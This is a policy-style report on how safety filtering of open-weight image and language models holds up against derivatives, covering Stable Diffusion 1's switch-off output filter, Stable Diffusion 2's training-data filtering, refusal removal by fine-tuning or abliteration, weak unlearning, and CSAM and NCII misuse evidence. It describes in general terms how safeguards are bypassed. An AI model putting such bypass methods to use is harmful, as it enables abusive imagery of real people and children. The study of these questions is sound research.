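# How safety filtering of open-weight models affects later fine-tuning and misuse

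## Open weights, safety filtering and derivatives

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone can download, run and change. Weights, also called parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts, and they determine how the model turns a request into text, an image or a video. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on servers it controls and lets people use the model only through a website or a programming interface.

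Developers of both open-weight and closed models try to keep them from producing certain material, such as instructions for weapons or sexual images of real people. Safety filtering is a loose name for these efforts. It is weaker for open-weight models because the people it is meant to restrain have the model itself and can alter it. Many people do so, mostly for harmless reasons, and publish the resulting models, which are called derivatives. Some derivatives are made for abuse. The gravest abuses of image and video models are non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), meaning sexual images of a real person made or shared without consent, and child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Filtering before release might reduce such misuse, or it might just lead people to use another model or restore what the developer removed. Most of the evidence on which of these happens comes from releases since August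 2022.

### What downloading the weights allows

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) lists five properties that set open models apart. More people can get them, and users can customise them more freely and run them on their own hardware. The developer cannot withdraw the model or monitor how people use it.

Many of the benefits of open release come from these same properties. A hospital can run a model on patient records without sending the records to anyone. Researchers can study the weights directly, and speakers of a language that no large company serves can adapt a model to it by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller dataset. The practical barrier is hardware, and the requirements vary widely by type of model. Kapoor and colleagues point out that many well-known image generators run on a laptop or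 even a phone. The largest language models need far more computing power, and Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) infer in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that misuse of those models will come mainly from people with considerable resources.

A developer cannot recall an open-weight model after releasing it. It can delete its own copy from a hosting site, but copies that others have made still work and can be passed on. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) says that there is no "undo" function, and that releasing a repaired version does not solve the problem because people who profit from a flaw have every reason to keep the flawed copy. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models. In April 2025, OpenAI updated its closed chat model GPT-4o,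 then restored the old version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI cannot do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight language model it released that year, which the paper reports has over three million downloads a month.

### Where a safeguard can sit

A developer can place a safeguard in the training data, in the trained behaviour of the finished model, or in separate software around the model.

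Training-data filtering removes unwanted material before training, so the model does not learn from it. Someone who downloads the weights cannot recover the missing content by disabling a safeguard. They must teach it to the model, which takes examples of that content, computing time and some skill. The difficulty depends on what was filtered out. Casper and colleagues conclude from the tests so far, including several on language models in 2025, that filtering out an entire scientific or engineering domain gives a fairly durable safeguard, while filtering for simpler tendencies such as toxic language does not. Sexual imagery could belong to either category. Users can also get around filtering without further training, because a language model that never learned a subject can still answer questions about it when given a document containing the answers.

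Refusal training teaches a finished model to decline certain requests but leaves its underlying knowledge in place. Someone with the weights therefore only has to undo the refusals to reach that knowledge. An uncensored model is a derivative language model from which someone has deliberately removed the refusals, either by fine-tuning or by abliteration, which edits the weights directly without retraining. Tse and colleagues note that fine-tuning on common, harmless data can also erode refusals by accident.

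Some researchers have tried to match the durability of data filtering without its expense through "unlearning", training that suppresses knowledge a model already has. The results are weak so far. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reports that fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can reverse these techniques. Researchers who propose such defences often claim they resist thousands of hostile training examples, but Casper and colleagues report that the best withstand only several hundred training steps (small successive updates to the weights) when outside testers try to break them.

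An output filter is separate software that checks what a model produces and blocks some of it. Whoever runs the model decides whether to run the filter, so anyone running the model on their own computer can turn the filter off. Stable Diffusion 1, an image generator that Stability AI released in August 2022, is an early example. The same filter can work well when a company runs the model on its own servers, because customers cannot access the software.

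Developers of closed models use all of these safeguards at once. Bengio and colleagues call this strategy defence in depth, because each layer covers some of the gaps in the others. An open release removes the outer layers first, and keeping knowledge out of the model during training is the safeguard that takes the most work to reverse. Even so, published documents suggest that developers of open-weight models don't put most of their effort into the training data and into testing resistance to tampering. Casper and colleagues read the technical reports of ten of the most downloaded language-model families of 2025. Six mentioned choosing training data for safety, some of them in only a sentence or so. Only gpt-oss came with a malicious fine-tuning test, in which the developer trains its own model for harm before release to see how dangerous it becomes. Other developers may have done safety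 work that they didn't report, but outsiders can't tell from the reports.

### Derivatives and the chain from developer to user

There are several kinds of derivative. A fine-tune is a full new set of weights produced by further training. A LoRA adapter is a small file of trained weights that changes a model's behaviour without altering the original weights. Because it is small, it takes little compute to produce and is easy to share. A merge combines the weights of two or more models. A quantization is a compressed copy that stores each weight less precisely so that the model fits on a smaller machine.

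*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) mapped 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models. One of them, IBM's language model Granite 3.1, had 146 recorded descendants over five generations. Eighteen were made directly from IBM's release. Thirteen of these were quantizations, which repackage the model, and five were fine-tunes. Only two of the eighteen, both fine-tunes, had descendants of their own, so all the later generations came from those two.

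People modify image models differently from language models. Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues (2025), in *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models*, found that merging was about 35 times more common among language models than among vision models, and that vision models were rarely quantized. People who make derivatives of image models mostly use adapters, and more so with each generation of models. This matters for misuse because an adapter can add one narrow capability, such as generating the likeness of a particular person.

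Several parties are usually involved between the developer and the finished image. In *Video Deepfake Abuse*, Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025) trace the chain for sexual deepfakes. A developer releases a model through a hosting site such as Hugging Face or Civitai, a community site for image and video models. A modifier downloads it, specialises it and uploads the derivative, often to the same site, where another modifier may adapt it again. Somebody then builds an application on top, such as a website that "undresses" photographs, and a user with no technical skill only has to upload a picture. A more skilled user can skip the application and run the derivative at home. Kamachee and colleagues regard developers and hosting sites as the bottlenecks because they are few and the users are many.

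Other intermediaries only repackage models to make them easier to run. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, found that three of these accounted for over 22% of Hugging Face downloads of recent models in the year to August 2025. A developer's choices therefore reach most people through one or two intermediaries, and the licence terms may change along the way. Laufer and colleagues observed that derivatives tend to have more permissive licences than their parent models, sometimes departing from the parent's terms.

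### Switching, restoring and accepting

A person who wants something that a filtered model lacks can switch to an unfiltered model, restore the missing content by making or finding a derivative, or accept the filtered model as it is. The following model of that choice is deliberately simplified and was devised for this report, not taken from the literature.

Let the filtered model have quality *f*, and let the best unfiltered alternative have quality *u*. Let *v* be the value that the person places on the missing content, and *c* the cost of restoring it, counting money, time, skill and legal risk. Then:

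- accepting gives *f*;
- switching gives *u* + *v*;
- restoring gives *f* + *v* − *c*.

An ideal model, of quality *f* with nothing missing, would be worth *f* + *v*. Accepting falls short of that by *v*, switching by *f* − *u*, and restoring by *c*. The person picks the option with the smallest shortfall. They therefore restore only if the trouble of repairing the filtered model, *c*, is less than both *v* and its quality advantage over the rival, *f* − *u*.

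| Case | *f* | *u* | *v* | *c* | Accepting | Switching | Restoring | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good model, cheap repair | 10 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 10 | 9 | 12 | Restores |
| Close rival available | 10 | 9 | 3 | 2 | 10 | 12 | 11 | Switches |
| Little interest, costly repair | 10 | 6 | 1 | 3 | 10 | 7 | 8 | Accepts |

The developer controls only some of these quantities. It sets *f* and influences *c* through its choice of safeguard. An output filter leaves *c* near zero for anyone who runs the model on their own hardware, refusal training raises *c* a little, and training-data filtering can raise it further. Other developers set *u*, and a single strong unfiltered release raises *u* for everybody.

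The value of *c* can also change. The first person to restore the content has to do all the work, but if they upload the derivative, others need to do little more than download it. Tse and colleagues make the same point about tampering in general, noting that one modified copy can serve many users. A filter that would stop most people acting alone may therefore fail once one capable person has uploaded a derivative and a hosting site has kept it available.

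The model is heavily simplified. It treats quality and content as quantities that can be added, and it assumes that restoring recovers all of *v*, though a derivative may do this badly. It also assumes that a person uses one AI model at a time. In practice, someone can both accept and switch by keeping a filtered model for ordinary work and an unfiltered one for the rest.

### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the harm that a release adds to what existing models and tools already allow. If someone makes an abusive image with a derivative of a newly released model, the release may not have added to the harm, since the same person might have made the image with an older tool. Kapoor and colleagues base their analysis of open models on marginal risk and set out six steps for estimating it. The analyst identifies the threat and who would carry it out, describes the risk that exists without open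 models, describes the existing defences, gives evidence that open models add risk, estimates how easily new defences could address the added risk, and states what remains uncertain or assumed. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete.

They also worked through two cases. For software that finds security holes automatically, they judged the marginal risk low, because attackers had long had such tools and defenders could use the new ones too. That judgement covered the models of early 2024 and rested on a stated assumption that better models would not give attackers the advantage. For digitally altered NCII, they judged the marginal risk considerable, even though photo-editing software had made such images possible for decades and one automated service had produced over 100,000 of them before the current generation of models.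 Open image models could be fine-tuned to depict a particular person, and once someone had shared the derivative, people without any skill could use it.

In the simple model, a person who already gets the missing content from the unfiltered alternative sees their tools improve by *f* − *u* when a new model is released without a filter. With a filter, the improvement is *f* − *u* − *c*, or zero if *c* is larger than *f* − *u*. The filter cuts the improvement from 4 to 3 in the first row of the table, and from 1 to zero in the second. Filtering therefore reduces the improvement most when the new model is much better than any unfiltered one and the missing content is hard to restore, and it makes little difference when an unfiltered rival of nearly equal quality is already in circulation.

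An estimate of marginal risk is hard to interpret unless its author states the baseline. Kapoor and colleagues allow for several, including older technology and closed models. If every new model is compared only with last year's open models, each increase in risk may look small even when the total increase over time is large.

### What can be counted

Almost all the evidence on derivatives comes from uploads, downloads, tags and search results on public sites. *Beyond Visibility and Technical Reuse* (2026) warns against treating these as interchangeable measures. A model may have many descendants but never appear in an application, or appear in many applications but have no descendants.

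Download counts are less reliable than they seem. Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats* explains that the site counts every request for certain key files, including requests that only check a file without fetching it. According to Hugging Face's *Publisher Analytics*, the totals are not corrected for repeat downloads by the same person, and organisations can get detailed logs only for their own models and only if they pay. Longpre and colleagues had access to internal records, so they could count one download per user per day. They also dropped models with fewer than 200 downloads in total. Automatic software that keeps loading old models still inflated the figures, so for many comparisons they counted only downloads made within a year of the model's creation. This removes a lot of noise, but presumably also some real use of older models. They still call download figures "at best proxies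 for real usage".

Counts of derivatives depend on what uploaders choose to declare. *The ATOM Report* (2026), a survey of open language models, identifies derivatives by a tag that uploaders use to name the parent model. It excludes derivatives with five or fewer downloads and those that only repackage another model. Horwitz and colleagues found that fewer than 30% of models on Hugging Face have a named parent. Private collections are not counted at all. Uploaders who expect a hosting site to object to their modified model have even less reason to name its parent.

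The evidence on abuse is thinner still. Kamachee and colleagues looked at more than 50 websites, applications and chat groups where people share AI-made sexual content, but most offered no way to count content by model. They instead counted material labelled NSFW ("not safe for work", meaning sexual content) on six Reddit forums, Civitai, and an archive of Civitai's models. They assumed that models popular for NSFW content in general are also popular for non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII). This is a reasonable approach because searching for NCII itself would raise legal and ethical problems. However, much NSFW content shows cartoon characters or consenting adults, so a model's popularity for NSFW content may not reflect its use for NCII.

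The three responses to a filtered model also differ in how visible they are. Restoring the missing content is visible only if the modifier uploads the derivative. Switching is visible, if at all, as activity around another model. Accepting the filter leaves no trace, because the person uploads nothing and searches for nothing. If a filtered model has few sexual derivatives, people may therefore have given up on making them or switched to another model, and counting the filtered model's derivatives is not enough to tell which.

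## 2022: Stable Diffusion 1 and a filter users could switch off

Stable Diffusion 1, the first powerful image generator that anyone could download, came with an output filter and almost no other safeguard. Its history shows what people do with an image model when they can bypass its safeguard with almost no effort, and it provides a baseline for judging later releases with stronger filtering.

### The release of August 2022

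Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement* credits the model to a team led by Patrick Esser of Runway, a New York maker of AI video tools, and Robin Rombach of LMU Munich. Stability AI, a London start-up, supplied computing power and managed the release. It first gave the model to just over a thousand researchers, according to ETCentric's *Stability AI Releases Stable Diffusion Text-to-Image Generator* (2022). Somebody leaked the model before the public release, and users of the forum 4chan were soon making nude images with it, according to the French news site ActuIA. Stability AI released it to the public on 22 August.

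OpenAI had launched a comparable generator, DALL-E 2, in April 2022 but kept the model closed, so it could refuse requests to depict public figures, tighten its rules overnight or close an account. Stability AI, by contrast, had "released the whole thing", as the software developer Willison (2022) wrote in *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal*. Stable Diffusion needed 6.9 gigabytes of video memory, which many gaming computers already had.

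The CreativeML OpenRAIL-M licence allows commercial use, modification and redistribution. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* explains that the licence makes users responsible for using the model ethically and legally, and that anyone who redistributes the model must include the licence. The developers' list of misuses included impersonating people without their consent. But Stability AI could not see what people generated on their own computers, so the licence could at most give grounds for a complaint afterwards. Its copyright grant is also perpetual and irrevocable, which left the company little legal room to withdraw permission later.

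### How the filter judged an image

The filter worked on finished pictures. Boykis, in *Some notes on the Stable Diffusion safety filter*, goes through the code. The software passed each new image to CLIP, a model that turns pictures and text into vectors (long lists of numbers) in such a way that things with similar meanings get similar vectors. It then compared the image's vector *x* with 17 fixed vectors, each standing for a sexual concept. The measure was cosine similarity, which for a concept vector *c* is

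cos(*x*, *c*) = (*x* · *c*) / (‖*x*‖ ‖*c*‖)

and comes close to 1 when the two vectors point in nearly the same direction. Each concept had its own threshold, which the developers had set by hand. If the image exceeded any of the 17 thresholds, the user got a black square instead.

The test was crude enough that Boykis got the black square when she asked for a picture involving dolphins. She could not find out why, because the developers had published the 17 concepts only as vectors, and outside researchers had to reverse-engineer the words. All of them turned out to be sexual, so the filter did not check for gore or political fakes.

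The developers' model card, reproduced in DeepInfra's *Stable Diffusion v1-4*, recommends running the model with the filter, which is called the Safety Checker. In *Monet*, Wang, Xu and Lin (2026) tested the Safety Checker on six derivatives that their makers had advertised for harmful uses, with 34 harmful requests to each. It flagged 17% of the attempts. But only ten of the 34 requests concerned sex or nudity, and a filter designed to detect only sexual concepts would miss most of the others. Four newer mechanisms, which act before or during generation, flagged between 88% and 96% of the attempts.

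A better filter would have made little difference in 2022, because anyone running the model at home could leave it out. Hugging Face's packaged version included the filter by default, but Boykis notes that the model people downloaded to run themselves had none. Stability AI was open about this, describing the filter in its release post as removing outputs that "may not be desired by the model user" and adding that its parameters could be "readily adjusted". As described, the filter was a reasonable convenience, much like a search engine's safe mode, but it could not restrain somebody who wanted the images it blocked. Because it was so easy to remove, hardly anyone had a reason to switch to another model or accept the restriction.

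### LAION-5B and the Stanford study

With the filter off, the images the model could produce depended on its training images. These came from LAION-5B, an index of links to more than five billion captioned images on the open web. LAION, a German-founded nonprofit, had compiled the index largely from an existing archive of web pages, with some funding from Stability AI.

The developers used only parts of the index. According to CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card*, the earliest version was trained first on images with English captions and then on 170 million high-resolution images. Later training favoured images that scored well for attractiveness. None of these criteria removes sexual images. Google was more cautious with Imagen, an image generator it had built on a LAION dataset. Associated Press reporters O'Brien and Hadero (2023) recount in *Study shows AI image-generators are being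 trained on explicit photos of children* that Google decided in 2022 not to release the model after an audit found pornography and racist slurs in the dataset.

In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory showed in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* that LAION-5B also contained links to CSAM. He combined four methods. Cryptographic hashes find exact copies of files that child-protection organisations have already identified. Perceptual hashes, such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA, also find copies that someone has resized or compressed. Both recognise only known images, so Thiel also searched for pictures that closely resembled the matches and used classifiers (models that estimate what an image shows). The researchers did not look at the abuse images. They reported matches to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children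 (NCMEC), and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection confirmed them where possible, according to the Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*.

The study found 3,226 suspected instances, of which outside organisations validated 1,008, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse*. The suspected instances amount to roughly one link in 1.8 million. This figure covers the whole index, not just the portion that Stable Diffusion 1 learned from. The count may be too low because some illegal images had probably disappeared from the web between the model's training and Thiel's search.

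It is hard to say how much so small a fraction changed the model. Researchers had previously assumed that image generators produced abuse images by combining two things they had learned separately, adult pornography and ordinary photographs of children. Thiel wrote that the abuse images in the training data did not necessarily have a drastic effect beyond this ability to combine, but "likely" had some influence, and he was especially concerned about victims whose pictures appeared repeatedly. If he is right, deleting every known abuse image from the training data would be necessary for the victims' sake but would leave most of the capability in place. To remove it, a developer would also have to avoid training the same model on both adult sexual images and pictures of children.

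LAION took its datasets down before the report appeared. Eight months later it published a cleaned version with more than 2,000 links removed. The cleaned version helps anyone training a new model, but it cannot change weights that people have already downloaded.

### From one model to a family

Most people who wanted something new from Stable Diffusion 1 needed far fewer images than the billions used to train it. Within days of the public release, researchers at Google described a way to teach an image generator a new subject, such as a particular dog, from three to five photographs. They had developed it on a closed model, and hobbyists soon adapted it to Stable Diffusion. The subject could also be a person, and the photographs could come from a social media profile.

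At first, this kind of personalisation usually produced a complete new copy of the model, a few gigabytes in size. LoRA adapters made the results much easier to share. Researchers at Microsoft had invented the technique for language models in 2021, and by early 2023 hobbyists were using it for images. An adapter is often less than a tenth the size of the full model, and a user can add it to any compatible copy. It works only with models of the same architecture, so each adapter uploaded for version 1 gave other people another reason to stay with that version.

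Civitai opened in November 2022 and hosted these files with sample pictures, ratings and a search box. Most of what people shared there was harmless or at least legal, but harmful models also appeared early. Wang and colleagues searched eight hosting sites for image models whose descriptions advertise uses that the sites' rules prohibit or restrict, a broad category that includes pornography, copyright infringement and worse. The oldest they found dates from October 2022, two months after Stable Diffusion's release. Of the 23,947 they had collected by May 2026, all but 1,141 were LoRA adapters, and Civitai hosted more of them than any other site.

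### Evidence of abuse

Thorn, an American nonprofit that builds technology against child sexual abuse, reports in *Mitigating the risk of generative AI models creating Child Sexual Abuse Materials* that derivatives of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an October 2022 update, were the most popular means of making CSAM in the dark-web communities it studied. Thorn considers this version a particular risk because its training data contained CSAM and because it had learned from explicit images of adults alongside innocent images of children. The derivatives had been further trained on adult pornography, and Thorn says that hobbyists and informal groups, not companies, generally make such models. Some offenders also fine-tune on images of real victims to produce new abuse images of the same children.

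Thorn infers from this that even proper data cleaning by the original developers would probably have had limited effect unless the hobbyists had followed the same practices. Thorn acknowledges that it based this judgement on usage patterns rather than a comparison. The hobbyists started with a model that had already learned a good deal about naked bodies, so their work on version 1 cannot show whether they would have put the same effort into a model that had not.

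In June 2023, photorealistic AI-made images were less than 1% of the CSAM files in Thorn's sample of offender communities, and a later update put the share at around 1%. The share of sampled AI images that looked photorealistic rose from about 66% in the first analysis to 82.8% in the second. Thorn says this increase matches the findings of the Internet Watch Foundation, the British organisation that traces such material and has it taken down. Citing the foundation's work, Thorn also reports that offenders mainly use openly shared models. Realism matters because investigators looking for a child in danger must first work out whether the child exists.

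The American reporting figures rise far more steeply. NCMEC's CyberTipline takes reports of suspected child exploitation from the public and online services. NCMEC counted 4,700 reports involving generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. The 2024 reports were still a small percentage of that year's total, according to Thorn's *What the 2024 NCMEC CyberTipline report says about child safety*.

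These totals are counts of reports, not of images, offenders or children. They cover several kinds of case, including wholly synthetic images, altered pictures of known victims and blackmail with fake nudes. They do not separate open-weight models from closed ones or show which cases involved Stable Diffusion. The twentyfold rise in one year probably also reflects changes in who is reporting and what they look for. NCMEC attributes part of the 2025 growth in two other categories, online enticement and child trafficking, to a law that widened what companies must report. NCMEC also says that more than 275 direct victims of AI-made CSAM were identified in 2024 and 2025, which is a much smaller but firmer number. In many of these cases the offender was someone in the child's life.

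### Who released version 1.5, and who could withdraw it

Runway put version 1.5 on Hugging Face in October 2022, and Stability AI promptly asked the site to remove it. In *Legal issue(s)*, Hugging Face employee julien-c announced that Stability AI considered the upload a leak of its intellectual property, and invited both companies to explain themselves publicly. Runway's chief executive replied that the model continued work by Esser and Rombach under the existing licence, denied any breach, and thanked Stability AI for donating the computing power. Stability AI soon withdrew the request.

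Most users in the discussion took Runway's side. Several believed that Stability AI had been holding the model back until it could make sexual images harder to produce. One argued that this was pointless because people had learned to turn off the earlier version's filter "in no time", and that if future versions had restrictions built in, fewer people would upgrade. Stability AI tested that prediction when it released Stable Diffusion 2 the following month.

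After the Stanford study, Stability AI told the Associated Press that it had not released version 1.5 and hosted only filtered versions. This defence was fairly narrow, because the company had released version 1.4, trained on data from the same index, two months before Runway uploaded 1.5. Thiel, whose report called 1.5 the most popular model for making explicit imagery, urged legitimate sites to stop offering it. Lloyd Richardson of the Canadian Centre for Child Protection was less hopeful, because so many people already had the model on their own computers and it could not be taken back.

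The original page stayed up for another eight months. David Evan Harris, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, then asked Runway why the model was still available, and Runway removed it within days. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* dates the removal to the end of August 2024 and quotes Runway describing it as a "planned deprecation" of research models it no longer maintained. Thorn found no sign that other sites hosting the model had removed it.

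Even on Hugging Face the removal changed little. A record of models on the site shows that another account created an archive copy on 29 August, the day of the removal. When a user later complained on the site's forum that the original page had vanished, the reply in aki0327, in *[License Agreement Error] runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 returns 404* was to use a copy with the same content. In November 2025 Hugging Face listed 2.36 million downloads of the most popular copy over the preceding month. According to Hugging Face's *Image Generation*, a listing of image models, the figure had fallen to 1.51 million by March 2026, which was still close to the 1.78 million for Stable Diffusion XL, a successor from 2023. Automated requests inflate such counts, but this 2022 model remains among the more heavily downloaded image generators even though its publisher withdrew it. Most of the people who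 download it are presumably doing nothing wrong.

The latest evidence of harmful use comes from Wang and colleagues' collection of models. Of the 22,135 models with a declared parent, 4,812 (about 22%) derive from Stable Diffusion 1 or 2, which the hosting sites group together. Only the Stable Diffusion XL family is larger, with 7,917 models. The collection goes back to October 2022, so some of the 4,812 may be years old and little used. But they remain available, and anyone who finds a newer model too restrictive can use them without training anything.

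## November 2022 to 2023: Stable Diffusion 2, trained without most sexual images

Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 2.0 in late November 2022, a month after its dispute with Runway over version 1.5. It now relied mainly on filtering most sexual images out of the training data, a safeguard that users could not switch off. Version 2 has since become a standard example of filtering an open image model, because it came between a largely unfiltered version and a successor, SDXL, that people use heavily for sexual images. These comparisons do not cleanly isolate the effect of filtering, because Stability AI made other changes to version 2 at the same time and outsiders know little about SDXL's training data.

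### The filter and its threshold

Image generators such as Stable Diffusion are trained on captioned pictures with random noise added. The model learns to predict the noise, using the caption as a guide. It can then make a new picture by starting from pure noise and removing it step by step. A model trained on few pictures of naked bodies tends to draw them badly.

Stability AI began with a part of LAION-5B that one of its teams had selected for attractive pictures. According to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion 2.0 Release*, it then removed adult content with a detector from LAION. The detector gives each image a score, p_unsafe, between 0 and 1, which is roughly the estimated probability that the image is unsafe. The developer picks a threshold *t* and keeps an image *x* only if

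p_unsafe(*x*) < *t*

A lower threshold therefore removes more images. In their model card, which appears in Microsoft's *stabilityai-stable-diffusion-2-1*, the developers give a threshold of 0.1 and call it conservative. At that setting, Stability AI discarded an image even if the detector gave it an 85% chance of being harmless.

A strict filter removes many ordinary pictures of people along with the pornography. Suppose the detector gives a photograph of a swimmer a score of 0.3 and a nude a score of 0.9 (both numbers are invented). A threshold of 0.1 removes both pictures, 0.5 removes only the nude, and 0.98 keeps both. The harmless pictures that a nudity detector wrongly flags are mostly of people, because pictures of buildings or mountains contain no skin. Stability AI acknowledged the loss of pictures of people about two weeks after the release, in *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio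 Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022). It said the new dataset had improved the model's pictures of buildings, interiors, wildlife and landscapes, but the filter had "dramatically cut down on the number of people in the dataset", and users had to work harder to get good pictures of people.

### Stability AI's reasons

Emad Mostaque, the company's founder, explained the decision to users on Discord: "You can't have children and NSFW content in an open model," as quoted in The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests*. His concern was that a model that has learned about both can combine them, the same concern Thiel's study of LAION-5B raised a year later. Mostaque added that none of his critics had given him a comprehensible reason for publishing a model that contained both.

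The developer of a closed model has more ways to limit sexual images. A reader commenting on The Algorithmic Bridge's *Stable Diffusion 2 Is Not What Users Expected—Or Wanted* pointed out that Midjourney, a closed image generator, could train on sexual images because it could block requests on its own servers. Stability AI had to filter the training data instead, which the reader thought did much more damage to image quality.

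### A new text encoder

Stability AI also replaced the model's text encoder, which turns a user's request into vectors. The image-making part of the model uses these vectors at every step, so a name the encoder hasn't learned has little useful effect on the picture. Version 1 used OpenAI's CLIP. OpenAI had never published CLIP's training data, and Mostaque complained that "nobody knew what was in it". Version 2 used OpenCLIP, which LAION had trained on its own public data with Stability AI's support. Mostaque hoped this would give the company more control over later versions and perhaps let it offer artists an opt-out.

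The change made requests that named artists or celebrities less effective. Many users had been adding the name of Greg Rutkowski, a fantasy illustrator, to almost any request because it reliably produced dramatic, detailed pictures, but it no longer did so in version 2. Mostaque said this was because "OpenAI had loads of celebrities and artists, LAION does not", and that anyone who wanted them would have to put them back by fine-tuning. PetaPixel's *AI Image Generator Stable Diffusion Releases Controversial New Version* (2022) reports that he told The Verge there had been "no specific filtering of artists". According to The Algorithmic Bridge, however, Stability AI had removed most celebrity images from the data and deleted the names of well-known modern artists from the captions. The new encoder alone could explain the weaker results.

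Fear of lawsuits may also have played a part. In *Stable Diffusion's push to develop A.I. 'art' technology is like a sprint*, Meyer (2022) noted that Mostaque seemed reluctant to discuss legal motives for the artist and celebrity changes, and thought it reasonable to assume he had them.

Sexual deepfakes need a recognisable face as well as a body. The new encoder made version 2 less useful for making them, whatever its training data contained, because the model could depict fewer celebrities. The encoder also made version 2 incompatible with the LoRA adapters that hobbyists had made for version 1.

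### How much nudity remained

The filter reduced nudity but did not eliminate it. *Safe Latent Diffusion* (2023) compared versions 1.4 and 2.0 on 4,703 requests real users had typed into Stable Diffusion, covering seven kinds of objectionable content, including hate and self-harm. The researchers generated ten images for each request and used two automatic classifiers to identify inappropriate ones. For the sexual requests, the share of inappropriate images fell from 35% with version 1.4 to 29% with version 2.0. Across all seven categories, it barely changed, from 39% to 40%, which is unsurprising because Stability AI had filtered only for sexual content.

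A second test in the same paper found that the filter had a much larger effect when prompts didn't mention nudity. The researchers requested pictures of the bodies of people from 50 countries. Version 1.4 produced inappropriate images 36% of the time, and version 2.0 only 12%. Version 1 had learned to produce such images from its training data. Among the English-captioned LAION images that best matched each prompt, an average of 22% showed nudity, and for Japan over 90% did.

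Differences between the classifiers probably explain part of the gap between the two tests. One looks for many kinds of objectionable content and, according to the researchers, often flags harmless pictures. A count focused on nudity gives a clearer result for the later version 2.1. With the same prompts, *Safe and Reliable Diffusion Models via Subspace Projection* (2025) recorded 376 detections of explicit content for version 1.4 and 197 for version 2.1, a fall of 48%. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2023) found that version 2.0 could still generate nudity.

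All three papers compare version 2 with their own methods for suppressing unwanted content, so their authors had some interest in showing that filtering falls short. The comparison is also a little unfair for open-weight models. *Safe Latent Diffusion* cut the share of inappropriate images from the sexual requests to 6% on version 1.4, far better than filtering alone, but its method steers the model during image generation. Someone running the model at home can leave that step out, just as they could leave out version 1's output filter.

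Detectors also don't measure whether anyone would want the picture. A detector may still count a distorted body as nudity, so a model could produce half as much nudity by that count and be almost useless to someone looking for pornography. Users' complaints suggest that version 2 was close to this.

### The users' reaction

Much of the early anger was about the loss of artists' names rather than pornography. One user asked, "What did you do to Greg," and others complained that Stability AI had "nerfed" the model, gamers' slang for deliberately weakening something. The Algorithmic Bridge reported that "a step back" and "a regression" were the mildest descriptions on the main Stable Diffusion forum on Reddit. But PetaPixel quotes praise for how the new version interpreted requests and composed photographs, and one commenter on The Algorithmic Bridge welcomed the loss of artists' names because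 they thought it would make the technology harder to attack.

Kamachee and colleagues later collected Reddit comments about version 2. One user wrote that people had "abandoned" it because it could not generate sexual content. Another, posting in a thread that defended the model, conceded that it was "pretty poor for celebrities, artists, and NSFW content". The second comment is probably closer to why people were disappointed, but it lists effects of both the filter and the encoder. A few comments selected by researchers cannot show how common either complaint was.

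Many people expected the filter to fail quickly. Artnet News predicted that other people's versions would "almost certainly" undo the restrictions soon. It quoted a Reddit user who thought Stability AI would have fewer legal problems and the community would have a good model "once we add back what we want". Mostaque encouraged people to adapt the model. He compared Stable Diffusion to a pizza base on which the community could put its own toppings, and told critics that they could fine-tune it on sexual images themselves. He argued that adding content to a model is much easier than removing it, so it made sense to publish a clean base.

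That advice is hard to reconcile with his stated reason for the filter. If people could easily add sexual content, they would end up with a model that had learned about both children and sex, the combination he had said an open model must not have. The filter could still help by making that combination harder to produce and by ensuring that Stability AI did not produce it itself. How much it helped depended on how expensive it was to restore the content, which users disagreed about. One commenter on The Algorithmic Bridge argued that restoring art and sexual content would require expensive training "that only companies can afford".

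### Unstable Diffusion's attempt at a replacement

Unstable Diffusion, a community that made sexual images with AI, made the best-known attempt to replace what Stability AI had removed. In December 2022 it launched a crowdfunding campaign on Kickstarter. In its pitch, quoted in Kotaku's *Kickstarter Suspends AI-Generated Image (Well, Porn) Project [Update]*, the group said that the last company to release open image models had given in to investors and published a "heavily neutered version" of its earlier model. The group avoided stating its aim too bluntly and, according to CBR, promised a model that could "better handle human anatomy".

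Game World Observer reported that the group planned to train on 75 million images. A hobbyist needs only a handful of pictures to teach a model one person's face, so the group evidently thought its task was much larger. It may have been right, since it wanted to restore bodies in general and artistic styles, and also to improve on version 1.

Unstable Diffusion also stated in its ethics guidelines that it planned to exclude all images of children from its training data. Mostaque had said that an open model could contain children or sexual content but not both. Stable Diffusion 2 left out most sexual images, and the group proposed to leave out children instead. If it had succeeded, its model would have been safer in one respect than version 1.5, which was trained on both. Excluding children would not have protected adults from non-consensual images, and someone else could still have fine-tuned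 the model on images of children.

The campaign passed its initial goal and raised $56,177 from 867 people before Kickstarter suspended it and refunded the backers. Kickstarter said it was considering whether such projects copied artists' work without consent and whether they put anyone at risk of harm. Unstable Diffusion blamed "a loud subset of artists" and asked supporters to contribute through its own website. The campaign shows that some people would pay to restore the missing content. It is weaker evidence of how technically difficult that would be, because Kickstarter refunded the money before it could be spent.

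### Version 2.1 loosens the filter

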